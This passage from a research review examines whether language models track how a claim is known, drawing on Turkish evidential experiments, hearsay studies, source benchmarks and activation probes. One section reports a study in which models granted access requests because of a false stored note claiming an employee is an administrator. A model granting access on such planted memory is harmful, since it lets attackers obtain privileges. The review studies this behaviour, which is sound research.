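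The same study gives a reason for caution when a probe fails to transfer. Some of Jayabahu's probes had learned to read a value stated in the prompt, and one had an AUROC of only 0.282 when the model had to infer the value. New probes trained on the inferred version reached 1.000 by layer 24, although the two figures come from different subsets of the trials. By analogy, a probe trained on "reportedly" and "I saw" may fail on the pier and the phone call even if the activations distinguish those situations in some other way. Researchers should therefore train a separate probe on the unmarked situations before concluding that the distinction is missing.

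## Whether model outputs respond to how a claim is known

Probes need a model's activations, which companies do not provide for most commercial models. Anyone can study a model's outputs, which also allow a simpler first test. If changing only the evidence for a claim changes the verb ending, stated probability or decision in the output, the model's processing must have responded to something about that evidence.

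Five studies from 2026 run tests of this kind, varying the reliability of a source, the confidence of the wording, or whether a claim is presented as fact or hearsay. None compares someone who saw an event with someone who only heard about it, so the studies bear on evidentiality less directly than their topics suggest.

### Seventy-five speakers finish a sentence

Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native Turkish speakers living in Turkey to supply the missing last word of sentences. One sentence began "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water", and another "According to the lady next door, the water". Either could naturally end with *kesildi* or *kesilmiş*, which both mean "was cut off", and the suffix shows which past form the speaker preferred. Other trusted sources included the Official Gazette and a hospital's notice board. The distrusted ones included an anonymous Telegram group,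 a random passer-by and an Instagram group "sharing false news". In a separate study, people rated the sources' credibility, and the researchers revised or removed sentences that did not produce the intended difference.

Each speaker completed 60 sentences: 20 with a trusted source, 20 with a distrusted one and 20 fillers that the analysis leaves out. The remaining 3,000 answers divided as follows:

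| Source | -DI | -mIş | Neither | -DI among scorable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 727 | 347 | 426 | 67.7% |
| Distrusted | 548 | 509 | 443 | 51.8% |

Speakers preferred -DI to -mIş by about 2.1 to 1 when the source was trusted and by about 1.1 to 1 when it was distrusted, so trust roughly doubled the odds of choosing -DI. The odds ratio was nearly the same, 2.03 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.65 to 2.49), when the researchers compared only sentences with matching content. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the test treats all answers as independent although each speaker gave 40.

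All of these sentences use "according to" to attribute the claim to somebody else, so the evidence is a report in both conditions and only the reliability of the source changes. If -DI marked direct evidence, speakers should have avoided it throughout, yet they used it in 1,275 of the 2,131 scorable answers. One reason may be that "according to" already names the source, so -mIş would add little. The result also fits Meriçli's proposal that -mIş marks evidence that is second-best or worse, since few people have better evidence about a town's water supply than the town hall. Karakaş and Şimşek do not claim to have settled whether -DI is a direct evidential or a plain past tense.

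A model could therefore match these speakers exactly without distinguishing seeing from hearing.

### Ten models and three prompts

Karakaş and Şimşek then gave ten language models 200 sentences of the same kind, half of them with trusted sources, and ran each sentence three times. The models ranged from a small Turkish GPT-2 to the open multilingual models Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. One, judging by its name, was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b adapted to Turkish astrology.

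The first prompt asked for the verb that best fitted the blank. Many answers contained neither suffix, and the share of runs with scorable answers ranged from zero for one model to 64.5 per cent for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 used -DI in 98.5 per cent of its scorable answers with trusted sources and 88.9 per cent with distrusted ones, a shift in the same direction as the speakers'. A Turkish version of Gemma 2 9B showed a smaller shift in that direction. The model Orbita used -DI more often with distrusted sources (81.5 per cent) than with trusted ones (67.5 per cent).

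All three differences were statistically significant in the published tests, but those tests count each sentence up to three times. Gemma 3 has 387 scorable answers, 64.5 per cent of 600 runs, from only 200 sentences. The researchers also used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the repeats add little evidence. Orbita's reversal had a p-value of 0.018, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2 per cent of the time. It might not be significant if each sentence were counted once.

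The second prompt asked explicitly for the past tense, and this time the researchers counted by sentence. Gemma 3 now gave a scorable answer for 96 per cent of the sentences. It chose -mIş for 2 sentences with trusted sources and 15 with distrusted ones (p = 0.0015). Multiplying this p-value by seven, the number of models for which the study reports a test, gives about 0.01, so the result would still be significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the third prompt, the models chose between two supplied verbs, option A with -DI and option B with -mIş.

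For seven of the models, all three prompts produced a usable comparison. The figures are the percentage of -DI with trusted sources minus the percentage with distrusted ones, which was 15.9 points for the Turkish speakers:

| Model | Open blank | Past tense requested | Choice of two verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +9.6 | +13.4 | +12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Turkish) | +6.9 | +2.2 | +16.0 |
| Orbita | −14.0 | +18.1 | +7.0 |
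| gpt-oss-20b (astrology) | −20.4 | −9.7 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | +5.7 | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Novus 7B | +2.9 | −9.5 | +1.0 |
| WiroAI 8B | −3.7 | −2.0 | +4.2 |

Only the two Gemma models shifted in the same direction as the speakers under every prompt. Orbita's shift reversed from −14.0 to +18.1 points, although the second figure is based on only 44 scorable sentences.

The forced choice looks the most consistent, but none of its differences is significant after correction for multiple tests. Nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level have about a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's method compensates by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. This raised the astrology model's value from 0.019 to 0.173 and Gemma 2's from 0.033 to 0.268. Losing significance doesn't rule out an effect. Gemma 2's 16.0 points match the speakers' difference,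 but 200 sentences are too few to rule out chance across nine models. Eight of the nine also shifted in the expected direction, and the ninth always chose -mIş. That agreement suggests a weak real trend, but all the models were tested on the same sentences, so a quirk of those sentences could have shifted them together.

Karakaş and Şimşek also score each forced choice as correct if the model picks -DI for a trusted source and -mIş for a distrusted one. The models that answered scored between 50 and 58 per cent, which the study describes as close to chance. However, the Turkish speakers' scorable answers would score only 58 per cent by this rule, because they often used -DI with distrusted sources too. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that the models differ from people, and the instability across prompts is better evidence.

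The researchers also examined attention, the weights that determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. In about nine out of ten sentence pairs, the last token of the prompt in Gemma 3 put more attention on the source phrase when the source was distrusted. Gemma 2 showed no consistent difference. The researchers warn that the source phrases differ in length, and a longer phrase can receive more attention simply because it has more tokens.

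### A fact learned and a fact reported

Jhang changes how the evidence is presented instead of the identity of the source. In the example of the wet ground and the festival, the model would be asked how likely it is that it has rained, in one prompt without the news of the festival and in another with it. The news would take one of two forms: "Here is something else you learned: a water-splashing festival is being held nearby", or "Someone said that a water-splashing festival is being held nearby". Jhang tests whether the second form changes the model's probability less.

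The actual items came from an existing dataset based on image captions. Each of the 240 items had one sentence that should raise the probability of a statement and one that should lower it. If *p*₀ is the probability before the new information, *p*<sub>up</sub> the probability after the supporting sentence and *p*<sub>down</sub> the probability after the opposing one, the average movement in the right direction is

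½[(*p*<sub>up</sub> − *p*₀) + (*p*₀ − *p*<sub>down</sub>)] = ½(*p*<sub>up</sub> − *p*<sub>down</sub>).

A model that answers 75 per cent after the supporting sentence and 35 per cent after the opposing one has moved by an average of 20 points, half the difference between the two answers, whatever its starting point.

Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and means of access. With the wording "you learned", their answers moved by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. With "someone said", the answers of 13 configurations moved significantly less, and the reduction ranged from 2.0 to 8.9 points. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, moved by 25.3 points after learned information and 5.4 points less after hearsay. The study found no reliable difference for gpt-oss-120b or the small Qwen3.5 4B. Jhang had set 5 points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter, and only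 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite clearly exceeded it after correction. It is unclear whether these reductions are too small, because nobody measured how far people's answers move on the same items.

The models also moved in the wrong direction more often, whereas a listener who merely discounts hearsay should move less but in the same direction. For OLMo 2 7B, an open model, the share of these reversals rose from 16 to 22 per cent, and it rose in all seven configurations for which the study compares the two wordings. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may imply that the speaker has doubts, or may lead the model to reason about the conversation instead of the claim.

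Simple discounting could still explain part of the increase. When the researcher asked OLMo 2 7B and a locally run Qwen3 8B the same question twice, each model's two answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average. If hearsay makes the real movement smaller, this noise will more often push the measured movement to the wrong side of zero.

Noise is an unlikely explanation for the most extreme cases. In one item, two college football players are in the middle of a game, and the new information is that all the players are 10 years old. Before this information was added, Gemma 4 26B gave the statement being tested a probability of 80 per cent. The probability fell to 0 when the prompt presented the players' age as something learned, and rose to 100 when the prompt presented it as something "someone said". The model seems to have disregarded the report as incompatible with college football, although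 that would not explain why the probability rose above 80 per cent.

The two wordings differ in certainty, presupposition and reliability all at once. "You learned" presupposes that the information is true, much as "know" does, while "someone said" leaves open whether it is true and attributes it to an anonymous person. "Learned" also does not indicate direct evidence, since people learn many things by hearing them. A test of evidence type would need further versions, such as "You saw that the players are all 10 years old" and "Their coach said that the players are all 10 years old".

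### Asking for five numbers instead of one

Jhang also varied how the models gave their answers. In the direct format, a model reported one probability. In the other, it listed five probabilities with weights, and the study took the weighted average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 once gave 15, 20, 12, 25 and 8 per cent with weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 16.95 per cent.

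The five-number format made extreme answers rarer in every configuration, but it also made most models less responsive to the new information. OLMo 2's movement fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points, a drop almost three times the effect of hearsay on that model. GPT-6.1 Sol's movement fell by only 2.5 points, less than half its hearsay effect, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's showed no reliable drop. A researcher who used only this format with a small model could easily miss a response to hearsay.

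The spread of the five numbers can also indicate how uncertain a model is. In 9 of the 15 configurations, the numbers were closer together after learned information than before it, and more spread out after hearsay than after the same information presented as learned. One would expect this pattern if hearsay left a model less certain. However, the differences were small, and Qwen3 8B's numbers were closer together after hearsay. Jhang looked for the pattern only after seeing the results.

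Reasoning in writing before answering reduced the difference between "you learned" and "someone said" for GPT-4.1 mini but increased it for GPT-4o mini. The study computed the AUROC for telling supporting sentences from opposing ones by how much they changed the model's answer. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was 0.907 with "you learned" and 0.817 with "someone said". When the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning, these figures rose to 0.939 and 0.902, which narrowed the gap from 0.090 to 0.037. For GPT-4o mini, the gap grew from 0.031 to 0.051. With only 30 items per model, neither change is strong evidence about how reasoning affects models' responses to hearsay.

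### An authority, a brother and a rumour

Du and colleagues used false claims that contradict what a model already knows. They expressed each of 3,462 false facts in 19 ways, giving 65,778 prompts, and analysed the answers of 16 open models. After reading that London is the capital of France, a model had to answer both "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?". They counted it as following the prompt only if it answered "no" and then "yes". They left out facts the model did not know.

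The researchers measured the context-following rate, which is the number of answers that follow the prompt divided by the number that follow either the prompt or the model's memory. If 30 pairs of answers follow the prompt, 60 follow memory and 10 are inconsistent, the rate is 30 / (30 + 60), or 33 per cent. They then ranked the 19 wordings within each model and tested whether a wording's average rank differed from what random shuffling would produce.

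Appeals to an authority such as the World Factbook ranked significantly higher than chance, and reports of what "my brother believes" ranked significantly lower. Neither "I've heard that" nor the plain statement differed significantly from chance. The test compares each wording with a mixture that also includes sarcasm, counterfactuals and baby talk, so these results don't show that the models treated hearsay like a plain statement.

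The low rank of the brother's belief is hard to attribute to distrust of a source. "My brother believes that London is the capital of France" can be true even though Paris is the capital, so a model can answer "Paris" without rejecting anything the user said. "Believes" also sounds less certain than "according to", and uncertain wording may lower acceptance on its own. In the same study, models were significantly less likely to accept a claim worded with "might be", which doesn't refer to any source.

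Adding an eyewitness condition to this design would be difficult. Knowledge conflicts suit general facts, where a claim such as "London is the capital of France" contradicts the model's stored answer, but nobody can witness that kind of fact. Direct evidence mostly concerns particular events, such as a certain ferry leaving at noon, and the model has no stored answer about those.

Models also differ in how they respond to individual markers. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, had five models decide on access requests using a stored note about an employee named Alice. The note always claimed that she was an administrator, but its wording varied. These are the percentages of requests that each model granted on the strength of the false note:

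| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| "probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "a user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the plain statement are identical because of the mix of requests, so 81 per cent is effectively the maximum. The verb evidently mattered more than the source. Four of the five models granted almost as many requests as possible after "a user states", but all five granted none after "a user thinks", although both phrases name the same source.

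"Reportedly" and "rumor has it" both mark a claim as hearsay from unnamed people. Kwon found that most of the models acted on claims marked "reportedly" as they did on flat statements, while four of the five never acted on claims marked "rumor has it". A model that responded only to evidence type should treat the two alike. Human readers might well treat them differently too, since newspapers use "reportedly" for claims they consider worth printing and "rumor" suggests that a claim may be false. The models could therefore be responding sensibly to the reliability or confidence that each phrase conveys. These results come from one constructed task with a handful of fixed wordings and models that are no longer the newest, so the ranking of markers may not hold elsewhere.

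### Recognising the better source and relying on it

In most of these experiments, how reliable a source seems depends on what the model associates with words such as "municipality" or "rumour". *What Counts as Evidence?* instead gives each source a numerical track record. Two observers disagree about something, such as which of two rooms a parcel is in, and the prompt says that one has been correct in seven of eight reports and the other in four of eight. A second version of the prompt swaps only their records.

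The benchmark measures how much more often a model chooses answer B when B's observer has the better record than when A's does. If a model chooses B 90 per cent of the time when B's observer has the better record and 20 per cent of the time when A's does, the effect is 70 percentage points. A separate conversation tests whether the model can identify the observer with the better record. This helps show whether a model that doesn't use the records when choosing an answer can still identify the better one.

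| Model | Names the better source | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

Of the 13 models, these six all identified the better source almost perfectly, but they ranged from always following it to ignoring the records entirely. Qwen3.5 27B showed an effect of 0.7 points, which did not change when the analysis was restricted to scenarios in which the model had identified the better source both times.

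The benchmark does not define a right answer for these choices, but a short calculation suggests one. Suppose only two answers are possible and the records are exact accuracy rates. The chance that the better observer is right and the other wrong is proportional to 0.875 × 0.5, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.125 × 0.5, so the better observer's answer is seven times as likely to be correct. Eight past reports are a small sample, but there seems to be no good reason to ignore them completely.

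Part of the benchmark comes closer to evidentiality because it separates a new observation from a retelling. When a prompt repeated the same report, Qwen3.5 27B's choices changed by 2.0 points. They changed by 5.7 points when a second speaker passed on the first observer's report, and by a further 58.7 points when the second speaker reported its own observation instead. The model therefore treated an independent observation differently from a retelling. However, it received every claim as a report, and the prompt stated where each report came from. The effect also depended on the set-up. For GPT-6 Sol, making the reports independent shifted choices by 42.3 points in one arrangement and 0.7 in another.

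The study then tested whether changing the prompt could strengthen a model's weak response to the records. Adding a passage that restated the facts in the prompt, including the records, raised the effect of exchanging the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5 27B. The effect reached 64.4 points when the prompt set out the facts by source and gave an explicit rule for weighing evidence. For the smaller Qwen3.5 9B, the effect did not exceed 0.6 points under any of these prompts, although the rule made the model respond more to whether reports were independent.

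The restatement added no new evidence, so missing information could not have caused the larger model's original lack of response. The result with the rule is weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves, because part of the further increase probably came from the model following an instruction. Even a meaningless passage of similar length reduced Qwen3.5 27B's sensitivity to the order of the reports from 41.8 to 16.0 points.

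### From outputs back to activations

A model's probabilities can change without changing its answer. Suppose a model gives *kesildi* a probability of 99 per cent after the town hall's message and 80 per cent after the Telegram group's. If it always writes the more probable word, it writes *kesildi* both times, and the experiment records no effect. Researchers who use open models can avoid this by comparing the probabilities of the two verbs. That would also avoid unscorable answers, which led to the exclusion of over a third of the data even for Gemma 3 under the first Turkish prompt. Comparing probabilities would not solve the problem in the source benchmark, where the model can identify the better record when asked but does not rely on it in a different task.

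A model's answer can change between two prompts even if the model doesn't represent how the claim is known. The model computes its outputs from its activations, so different answers generally mean that the activations differed, but they would differ anyway because the prompts contain different words. For example, Turkish news reports may often use the suffix -DI after words such as "municipality", and gossip may often use -mIş after words such as "neighbour". A model that had learned only these associations could reproduce Turkish speakers' choice of suffix without representing either reliability or evidence type.

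One way to test this is to change the reliability of a familiar source. A prompt could explain that hackers have taken over the municipality's SMS service, or that the lady next door manages the waterworks. If the choice of suffix followed the new reliability, an association with the single word "municipality" could not explain it. *What Counts as Evidence?* already has this advantage because it exchanges two records between observers, so both versions contain the same records. A model that responds to the exchange has to connect each record with the right observer. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score is therefore harder to attribute to single words than the Turkish results are, although the test still concerns reliability.

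To separate evidence type from reliability, an experiment would have to vary both:

| | More reliable | Less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | watched the workers close the valve in daylight | glimpsed it through thick fog |
| Reported | read the town hall's text message | read it in an anonymous Telegram group |

If a model responds mainly to evidence type, it should use -DI more after the glimpse in the fog than after the town hall's message, because the speaker who caught the glimpse was there. If it responds mainly to reliability, it should do the opposite. The researcher would also need Turkish speakers' answers to the same sentences, since people might treat the glimpse as a basis for inference and choose -mIş. A preference for -DI after the glimpse would be much better evidence that the model responds to evidence type than any existing output study provides, but it could still come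 from many small associations between words such as "glimpsed" and the suffix.

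## Probes for the source of a claim stated in the text

To test directly whether a model represents how a claim is known, researchers could train a probe on activations for direct, reported and inferred claims, with the markers spread evenly over the three types, and then try it on situations described without markers. No published study appears to have done this, although a recent or little-known one may exist. Karakaş and Şimşek come closest in subject, but they examined outputs and attention rather than training probes. The available evidence is therefore indirect and comes from probes for related properties, such as how well research supports a medical claim or whether a passage of reasoning makes a deduction.

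Kwon, who varied the wording of notes about an employee's access rights, also trained a linear probe on embeddings, the vectors a memory system uses to look up stored notes. The probe separated hedged notes from confident ones without error, even for entities absent from its training data. But a new name doesn't change the hedging words, so a classifier that only detected words such as "probably" might have done equally well. Hedging also expresses certainty, which can vary within a single evidence type.

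*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes two existing collections of labelled text that could support a better probe. FactBank marks, for each event in a text, whether the author or someone else presents it as fact, and CommitmentBank rates how committed a speaker is to an embedded claim. A probe trained on these labels would measure who vouches for a claim and how strongly, but not how that person knows. In "Ana said that the ferry had left", Ana vouches for the departure whether she saw it from the pier or heard about it on the radio.

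### Grades of medical evidence

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) is the broadest study of a related property, covering 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Tayebi Arasteh tested whether a probe could recover how strongly research supports a medical claim, graded as high, moderate, low or very low. Several large randomised trials would justify a higher grade than one small study or an expert's opinion.

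These grades measure the strength of the evidence, which is closer to source reliability than to evidence type. The claims are bare assertions that a treatment or service has some effect, with no mention of the research behind them, so a model would have to recall that research or infer the grade from how people write about it.

Tayebi Arasteh ran 20,611 graded claims through each of 22 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each claim, at every layer. He trained a linear probe to predict the grades on 14,425 of the claims, used another 3,093 to choose the best layer, and tested the probe on the remaining 3,093. Each model's score was the average of four AUROCs, which measured how well the probe distinguished each grade from the other three. The scores ranged from 0.695 to 0.757, with a median of 0.718. When he shuffled the labels before training, the median was 0.448.

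The shuffled comparison makes the result look slightly better than it is. The probes scored 27 points higher than the comparison on average, but their median score is only 22 points above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The comparison also can't show whether the probes detected anything beyond the wording of the claims.

The median probe chose the right grade for 47.0 per cent of the test claims. The study compares this with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four grades, but always answering "low" would be right 48.5 per cent of the time, because 1,501 of the 3,093 claims had that grade. Only two of the 22 probes clearly beat 48.5 per cent. The AUROC is better evidence than accuracy that the probes detected something about the grade, because it measures how well they rank the claims, and a constant answer would score no better than chance.

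### The gap between decoded and stated grades

Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to grade the test claims themselves. Without examples, 16 of the 22 gave usable answers. The other six either gave nearly every claim the same grade or did not follow the format. Median accuracy was 22.2 per cent without examples and 21.8 per cent with eight, compared with about 47 per cent for the probes on the same claims. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence strength that they do not express.

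Part of this gap probably comes from how common each grade was. The probe learned during training that about half of the claims were "low". The prompt didn't give the models this information, and the eight examples, two for each grade, suggested that all four grades were equally common.

Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it measures whether claims with stronger evidence tend to receive higher grades. It was 0.342 for the median probe, −0.034 for the grades stated without examples and 0.075 for those stated with examples. The median probe therefore still did better after allowing for the proportions, though its correlation was modest.

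The grades may explain some of what is left. About 96 per cent of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of automatically extracted trial findings. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by an automatic score for risk of bias and called the top band "moderate", the middle band "low" and the bottom band "very low". A model given only "the drug reduced pain" has no information about how well the researchers ran the trial, so its failure to state the right band is weak evidence that it represents the band internally but leaves it out of its answer.

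A probe trained on thousands of labelled claims can find patterns that the model has never learned to connect with the words "strength of evidence". Tayebi Arasteh accepts that better prompts or light fine-tuning might narrow the gap. More seriously, a classifier with no access to the activations predicted the grades better than any of the probes did.

### Wording, topic and the origin of the claims

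Each control in the clinical study removes something that a probe could use in place of evidence strength:

| Test | AUROC (median over models for the probes) |
|---|---|
| Word counts, without activations | 0.789 |
| Probe on activations | 0.718 |
| Probe within a single collection of claims | 0.599 |
| Probe on topics absent from training | 0.580 |
| Probe on a grading system absent from training | 0.520 |

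The word-count classifier beat the best of the 22 probes. When Tayebi Arasteh gave a probe both the activations and the word-count score, the AUROC was on average 5.6 points lower than with the word counts alone, perhaps because the thousands of extra inputs made overfitting easier. After correction for the word-count score, the correlation between the probe's ranking and the true grades was 0.114, which was not significant in any model.

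The study also compared how often the probe and the word counts correctly ordered pairs of claims with different grades. The probe was right about 8 to 9 percentage points less often, regardless of how similar the two claims' wording was. The most useful pairs would have been nearly identical claims with different grades, the equivalent of minimal pairs, but the collection contained almost none.

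The probes scored 11 points higher than a classifier that used only sentence length, hedging and word frequency, so they picked up more than the crudest cues. However, the claims graded very low came almost entirely from Trialstreamer, while most of those graded high described medical practices that a later trial had overturned. These collections have different styles, so a classifier can often predict the grade by recognising the style, which is unrelated to the evidence.

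Topic had a similar effect. On topics absent from its training data, the median probe's AUROC was 0.387 for excessive alcohol use and 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. According to Tayebi Arasteh, the probe scored highest on topics whose claims all came from one collection because it could recognise that collection. Training on two grading systems and testing on a third removed most of this advantage, lowering the score to about that of the shuffled comparison.

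The effect of model size also suggests that the probes relied on wording. Among six Qwen3 models, the AUROC was highest for the smallest, at 0.757, and fell to 0.704 for the 14-billion-parameter model, even though a larger model should know more about medicine. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models' representations stay closer to the wording of the text, which makes individual words easy for a linear probe to detect.

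The study therefore gives little reason to think that the models represent evidence strength in a form that carries over between kinds of text. They may still have such a representation, since a linear probe at the last token could miss it. A probe for "reported" trained on natural text would face the same difficulty.

### Two sources and one template

Better-matched sentences can avoid some of these problems. Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, first used sentences that were not well matched, then repeated the experiment with better controls. They studied Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model, using 20 items per condition.

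They used the Jacobian lens instead of training a probe. This published tool converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for words the model is disposed to produce. They then added up the probabilities within each of three groups of words: support ("true", "correct"), refutation ("false", "myth") and hedging ("perhaps", "unclear").

The first experiment compared three kinds of prompt. In the first kind, an authoritative source asserted a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the prompt ended "Therefore, the claim that … is". The second presented a common myth as the user's belief and ended "the answer to whether … is". The third was a plain factual prompt, such as "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is".

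Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues initially found three striking patterns, but the prompts also differed in which words were likely to come next. "The claim that … is" naturally continues with "true" or "false", and "the answer to whether … is" with "it depends". The currency prompt has to be completed with the name of a currency. They therefore repeated the experiment with the same templates and different content.

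| First pattern | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting sources raised refutation words by 3.3 to 4.7 orders of magnitude | The weaker source confirms the fact | The template alone raised them by 2.4 to 3.5 orders |
| Hedging words outweighed refutation words after every false belief | The user states a true belief | No significant difference in hedging |
| Refutation words faded in the last layers, as if the model suppressed its verdict | The model continues the text | 17 of 20 continuations stated a verdict |

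None of the patterns survived as first described. A difference between conflicting and agreeing sources did remain when the researchers compared refutation words with support words. They measured the balance

*B* = log₁₀(probability of refutation words) − log₁₀(probability of support words).

If a template raises the probabilities of refutation and support words by the same factor, *B* stays the same. At layer 24, *B* averaged +1.42 for conflicting sources and −1.63 for agreeing ones. Refutation words were therefore typically about 26 times as probable as support words after a conflict, and support words about 43 times as probable as refutation words after agreement. The sign of *B* was correct for 18 of the 20 conflicts and 17 of the 20 agreements.

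The differences are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 20 items. *B* was higher for the conflicting version in 19 of the 20 matched pairs. But 20 items are too few to estimate accuracy closely, since 18 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 68 and 99 per cent. All 20 also share one template. The result was significant in all nine layers tested, but these are not independent confirmations because the layers belong to the same runs of the same model. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues call for a test with new items, new templates and a second model.

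The matched prompts also still differ in wording, because the last source denies the claim in the conflicting version and confirms it in the agreeing version. Perhaps "denies" simply makes "false" more probable and "confirms" makes "true" more probable. The model's continuations fit this explanation, because it often called true facts false when the last source denied them, even though the more authoritative source had confirmed them.

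Changing the order of the sources would help. One prompt could have the authority confirm the claim before the weaker source denies it, and another could put the denial first. Both would contain the same statements, so a difference in *B* between them would show an effect of order. If *B* matched the authority's statement in both, the model would have to connect each statement with its source. Even this result would concern the sources' reliability, since both provide reports.

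### Deduction as the nearest case of inference

Neither study tests inference. The closest work on inference looks at the steps of a model's own written reasoning. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, collected solutions to mathematical problems from three open models and divided them into passages with eight labels. Three of the labels roughly correspond to ways of knowing something:

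- **Extraction** takes information from the problem, as in "The problem says that two numbers add up to 10".
- **Recall** retrieves a known rule, such as the formula for the area of a circle.
- **Deduction** draws a conclusion, for example that a whole number greater than 3 must be at least 4.

Extraction resembles reported evidence, and deduction resembles inference from reasoning. Recall has no good match among the evidence types, and no label corresponds to direct perception.

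The researchers trained a linear method on the activations and tested it on new passages. They also trained classifiers on a passage's position in the solution and on its words. The AUROCs are averages over all eight labels:

| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

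Unlike in the clinical study, the activation probes outperformed the word-count classifier in every model, by 4 to 10 points. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the word-count classifier used only the passage itself, while the activations can also contain information from earlier text. For example, if the preceding sentence ends "so we need the formula for a circle", the next passage is probably recall. A word-count classifier given that sentence might also do better.

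Jeong and colleagues confirmed that the earlier text contributes to the probe's score. When they prevented the first token of a passage from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, the score for the correct label fell on average. In the version with a separate comparison on fiction, the fall was significant for five of the eight labels, including extraction and recall but not deduction.

A more direct test of the role of wording compared passages in groups of three. Passage A might be a deduction, B a different kind of step with similar wording, and C another deduction with different wording. Suppose the probe's deduction scores are 3 for A, 1 for B and 2.5 for C. A differs from B by 2 and from C by 0.5, so the effect is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A positive effect means that A's score is closer to C's, the other deduction, than to B's, the passage with similar wording.

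For deduction, the median effect was 0.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 1.41. The median was also positive for the other seven labels, but for three of them, including recall, the interval contained zero. The deduction result is fairly good evidence that overall similarity of wording does not explain the deduction score. The score could still depend on a few telltale words, such as "since" or "must", that deductions might share even when most of their other words differ.

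The researchers therefore also tested passages that contained words typical of a competing label. The deduction probe still had an AUROC of 0.835 for Qwen3 8B and 0.862 for Qwen2.5 7B. However, these passages could also contain words typical of deduction, so the test doesn't fully separate the label from its markers. A stricter test would replace the words in matched passages, for example by removing "therefore" from a deduction and adding it to a recalled formula.

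Deduction was also one of the harder labels. When the researchers averaged the activations over each passage, it had the lowest AUROC of the eight in Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3 8B. The labels add some uncertainty because GPT-5 assigned them from the text. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages, or 76 per cent. GPT-5 may itself have relied on words such as "therefore", in which case a probe trained on its labels would learn to rely on them too.

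Probes trained on mathematical problems also worked on science questions, where they detected deduction with an AUROC of 0.902. Labels for ordinary narrative were much harder to predict. Jeong and colleagues used the same method on a *Harry Potter* novel with five labels, including "assertion" and "speculation". The average AUROC was 0.665 at the best layer and 0.551 over all layers, compared with 0.936 for the reasoning labels. "Speculation" is arguably closer than algebra to inferential evidence in everyday language. But the novel provided only 100 training passages per label, and noisy labels could also have lowered the score, so the low score is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent such categories.

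Carrying out a deduction also differs from reading about someone else's conclusion. In "The berth was empty, so Ana concluded that the ferry had left", Ana makes the inference, and the model only has to understand the sentence. An obvious next experiment would apply the deduction probe to such sentences. If the probe also responded to "I got to the pier at one, and the berth was empty. The ferry left at noon", where no word signals the inference, this would be the best evidence so far for a general representation of inferred claims.

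### Truth under another name

Even when the wording is well matched, a probe could predict the source from the truth of the claim, because eyewitness claims in natural text may be true more often than rumours are. Suppose 80 of 100 direct claims are true, and 40 of 100 reported claims are true. A classifier that detects only truth, and labels true claims "direct" and false claims "reported", would be right about 80 direct claims and 60 reported ones, scoring 70 per cent without detecting the source itself.

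This concern is realistic because truth is often easy to decode. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of true and false statements: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), empirical, logical and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of its own kind and also worked well on the other four kinds.

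Logical truths depend on reasoning, empirical ones mostly on observation, and fictional ones on what an author wrote. The five kinds therefore differ in what makes a statement true, somewhat as evidence types differ in what supports a claim. A truth probe that works on all five evidently does not depend much on this difference. Training a probe to separate the kinds would not help much, because it could often do so from wording alone, such as "If A implies B" in a logical statement or the name Frodo in a fictional one.

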